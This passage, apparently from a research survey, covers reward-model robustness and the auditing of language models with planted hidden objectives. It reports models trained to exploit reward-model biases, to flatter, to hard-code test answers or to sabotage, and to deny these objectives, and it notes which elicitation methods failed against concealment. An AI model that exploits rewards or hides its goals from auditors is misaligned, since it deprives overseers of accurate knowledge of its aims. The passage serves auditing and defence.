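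*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness when the cue is an invented word. On one evaluation, misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, and to 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt's effect on the model's internal state predicts this risk better than the prompt's wording does. The more closely that state resembles the one during inoculated training, the more strongly the behaviour returns. A developer who checks only for prompts worded like the training prompt could miss others that have the same effect.

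Both papers that introduced the method tested it only in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers. Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and colleagues in which a related technique made models exploit faulty rewards less in reinforcement learning.

### Naming what should matter

In CoinRun, moving the coin protected the agent against two proxies at once, including one that a developer might not have thought of. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, apply a similar idea to reward models. Their method, Crome, needs no list of spurious features:

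1. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse and to change as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, since neither answer is relevant any more.

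The third step deals with features that change along with the intended quality. A clearer answer may also be longer, for example, and the second step alone would then reward length too. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma$ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities above, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

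The loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. A difference of 2 raises it to 1.13, so the loss penalizes the reward model for favouring the longer of two irrelevant answers.

The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. All three reward models started from the same language model with 9 billion parameters. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

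| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The gain over RRM was smaller with some other starting models, and on hard chat questions Crome sometimes did worse.

A second benchmark is more relevant to unnamed features. It changes prompts and answers in 23 ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text or code. Crome did best on 21 of the 23, although it had not been trained on these changes. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on the unchanged pairs, only slightly less than RRM's drop of 21.5%.

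Crome uses a list of the qualities that matter rather than a list of spurious features. The list of qualities is probably much shorter, but it can also be wrong. If the language model includes neat formatting among the qualities, Crome will strengthen the preference for answers with lists. The ties teach the reward model to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant, so it could satisfy them and still prefer the longer of two relevant answers.

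*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also strengthens the intended signal. It measures how well an answer matches the intention behind its prompt by predicting the prompt from the answer. Using this measure as an additional training signal raised a 9-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy by 3.6%. An answer can be on topic and still be false or flattering, so this measure covers only part of what a developer wants.

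A search can also identify spurious features after training. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six candidate biases, including prestigious language and redundant elaboration. Further training to reduce the discovered biases improved three reward models' results on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

### Could annotators serve as environments?

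Crome relies on an assumption familiar from invariant risk minimization (IRM). Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between true quality and reward would stay the same if different people labelled the answers, while the spurious correlations might change. Their method does not use the annotators' identities to test this assumption. An environment-based method would test it by treating each group of annotators or each data source as an environment.

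Lopez-Paz gives an example of why the source matters. If a training corpus repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model trained in the usual way will become more likely to say so. Comparing the statement with other sources of information reveals the error. Comparing annotators might similarly reveal one annotator's fondness for lists, if the others did not share it.

Some of the necessary variation seems to exist already. Annotators favoured lists in the Skywork data, but Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and formatting were associated with the rejected answers in one part of RewardBench2 (a newer version of RewardBench). Skywork combines several collections, so a developer could record each pair's source instead of pooling the collections.

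Two obstacles from the image experiments would remain. IRM would not detect a preference that all groups share equally, such as one for confident answers. Annotators may also disagree about qualities that should count, such as how cautious an answer is, and IRM could then discard a disputed quality and keep a shared liking for flattery.

### A planted objective

Even if training cannot rule out every proxy, auditors may still be able to find the wrong goal afterwards. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested this with a blind audit. They gave a language model a secret objective, then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective, and three of the teams found it.

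The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the original researchers planted it:

1. They trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.
2. They used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it act on these biases, but held five back.
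3. They trained it to conceal the objective.

The replication used the same design with a different model and a simpler training method. The new model also exploited the five biases that its training data described but that it was never trained to exploit. This is good evidence that it had learned something like a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and not only a set of separate habits.

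Before the concealment training, when a user asked why the model had given a figure as odds as well as a percentage, and why it had recommended documentaries, it readily attributed both habits to biases in the reward models used to train it. Afterwards, it denied any such pattern, and automated questioning almost never elicited an admission. In the original audit, asking the model to write the user's next message had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%. Both techniques failed on the replicated model.

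Looking inside the network was more informative. With a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found one internal feature that became active during three behaviours that looked unrelated from the outside, when the model recommended films, encouraged users to vote or added a country's population in brackets. But in the original model the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific content, and the researchers do not know whether finding it would have led an audit team to the objective.

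### Fourteen behaviours and an automated investigator

A human team can investigate a model blind only once, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The behaviours included flattery, hard-coding the answers to tests, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The agent could make ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

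With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped with some models but did worse than the best conversational tools.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing it and others on example conversations. The average success rate across tools was highest, at 51.3%, for models trained on documents and given weaker concealment training. It was lowest, at 22.2%, for models trained on example conversations and given stronger concealment training, and in that group no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

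The agent sometimes misidentified a planted behaviour even when it had direct evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent received summaries that described this but mistook it for sycophancy. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this. A tool that made the model write users' messages in effect found a distinguishing level for the hidden goal, because it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

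The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger current models may do considerably better. Other audits have had higher success rates on different targets. An agent in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent. The pair identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and correctly cleared two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs were not trained in concealment, which makes them much easier targets than those in AuditBench.

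### Planted and unforeseen goals

Nobody tells the auditor which feature or behaviour to look for, so in that respect a planted objective is like an unforeseen one. The audits therefore test discovery more directly than most of the image benchmarks, where the researchers choose both the shortcut and the groups used to measure it.

The way the models acquired their goals is less realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely over a long training run. Many of their models had also been trained on explicit descriptions of their own behaviour. A CoinRun agent gets no description of its tendency to go right, and a language model with an accidental proxy goal may not have a verbal description of it either. The lower success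 rates on models trained only on examples are probably a better guide to accidental goals, although even those examples were generated by a language model instructed to show the behaviour.

Concealment training, by contrast, makes a goal harder to find. A model that acquires a goal by accident may not tend to hide it, so plain questions and ordinary tests might reveal the goal more easily than they did here. That depends on whether the auditor happens to create a situation in which the goal affects the model's behavior.

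Researchers also know which objectives they planted, so in AuditBench a program could compare the agent's ten guesses with the truth. The agent, in turn, knew that there was something to find. An auditor of a newly trained model has neither advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their models had inherited from the original language model, so an agent could find a genuine problem and still score nothing for it. Outside a benchmark, the auditor would have to decide whether such a quirk was harmless, a symptom of a wrong goal, or the wrong goal itself.
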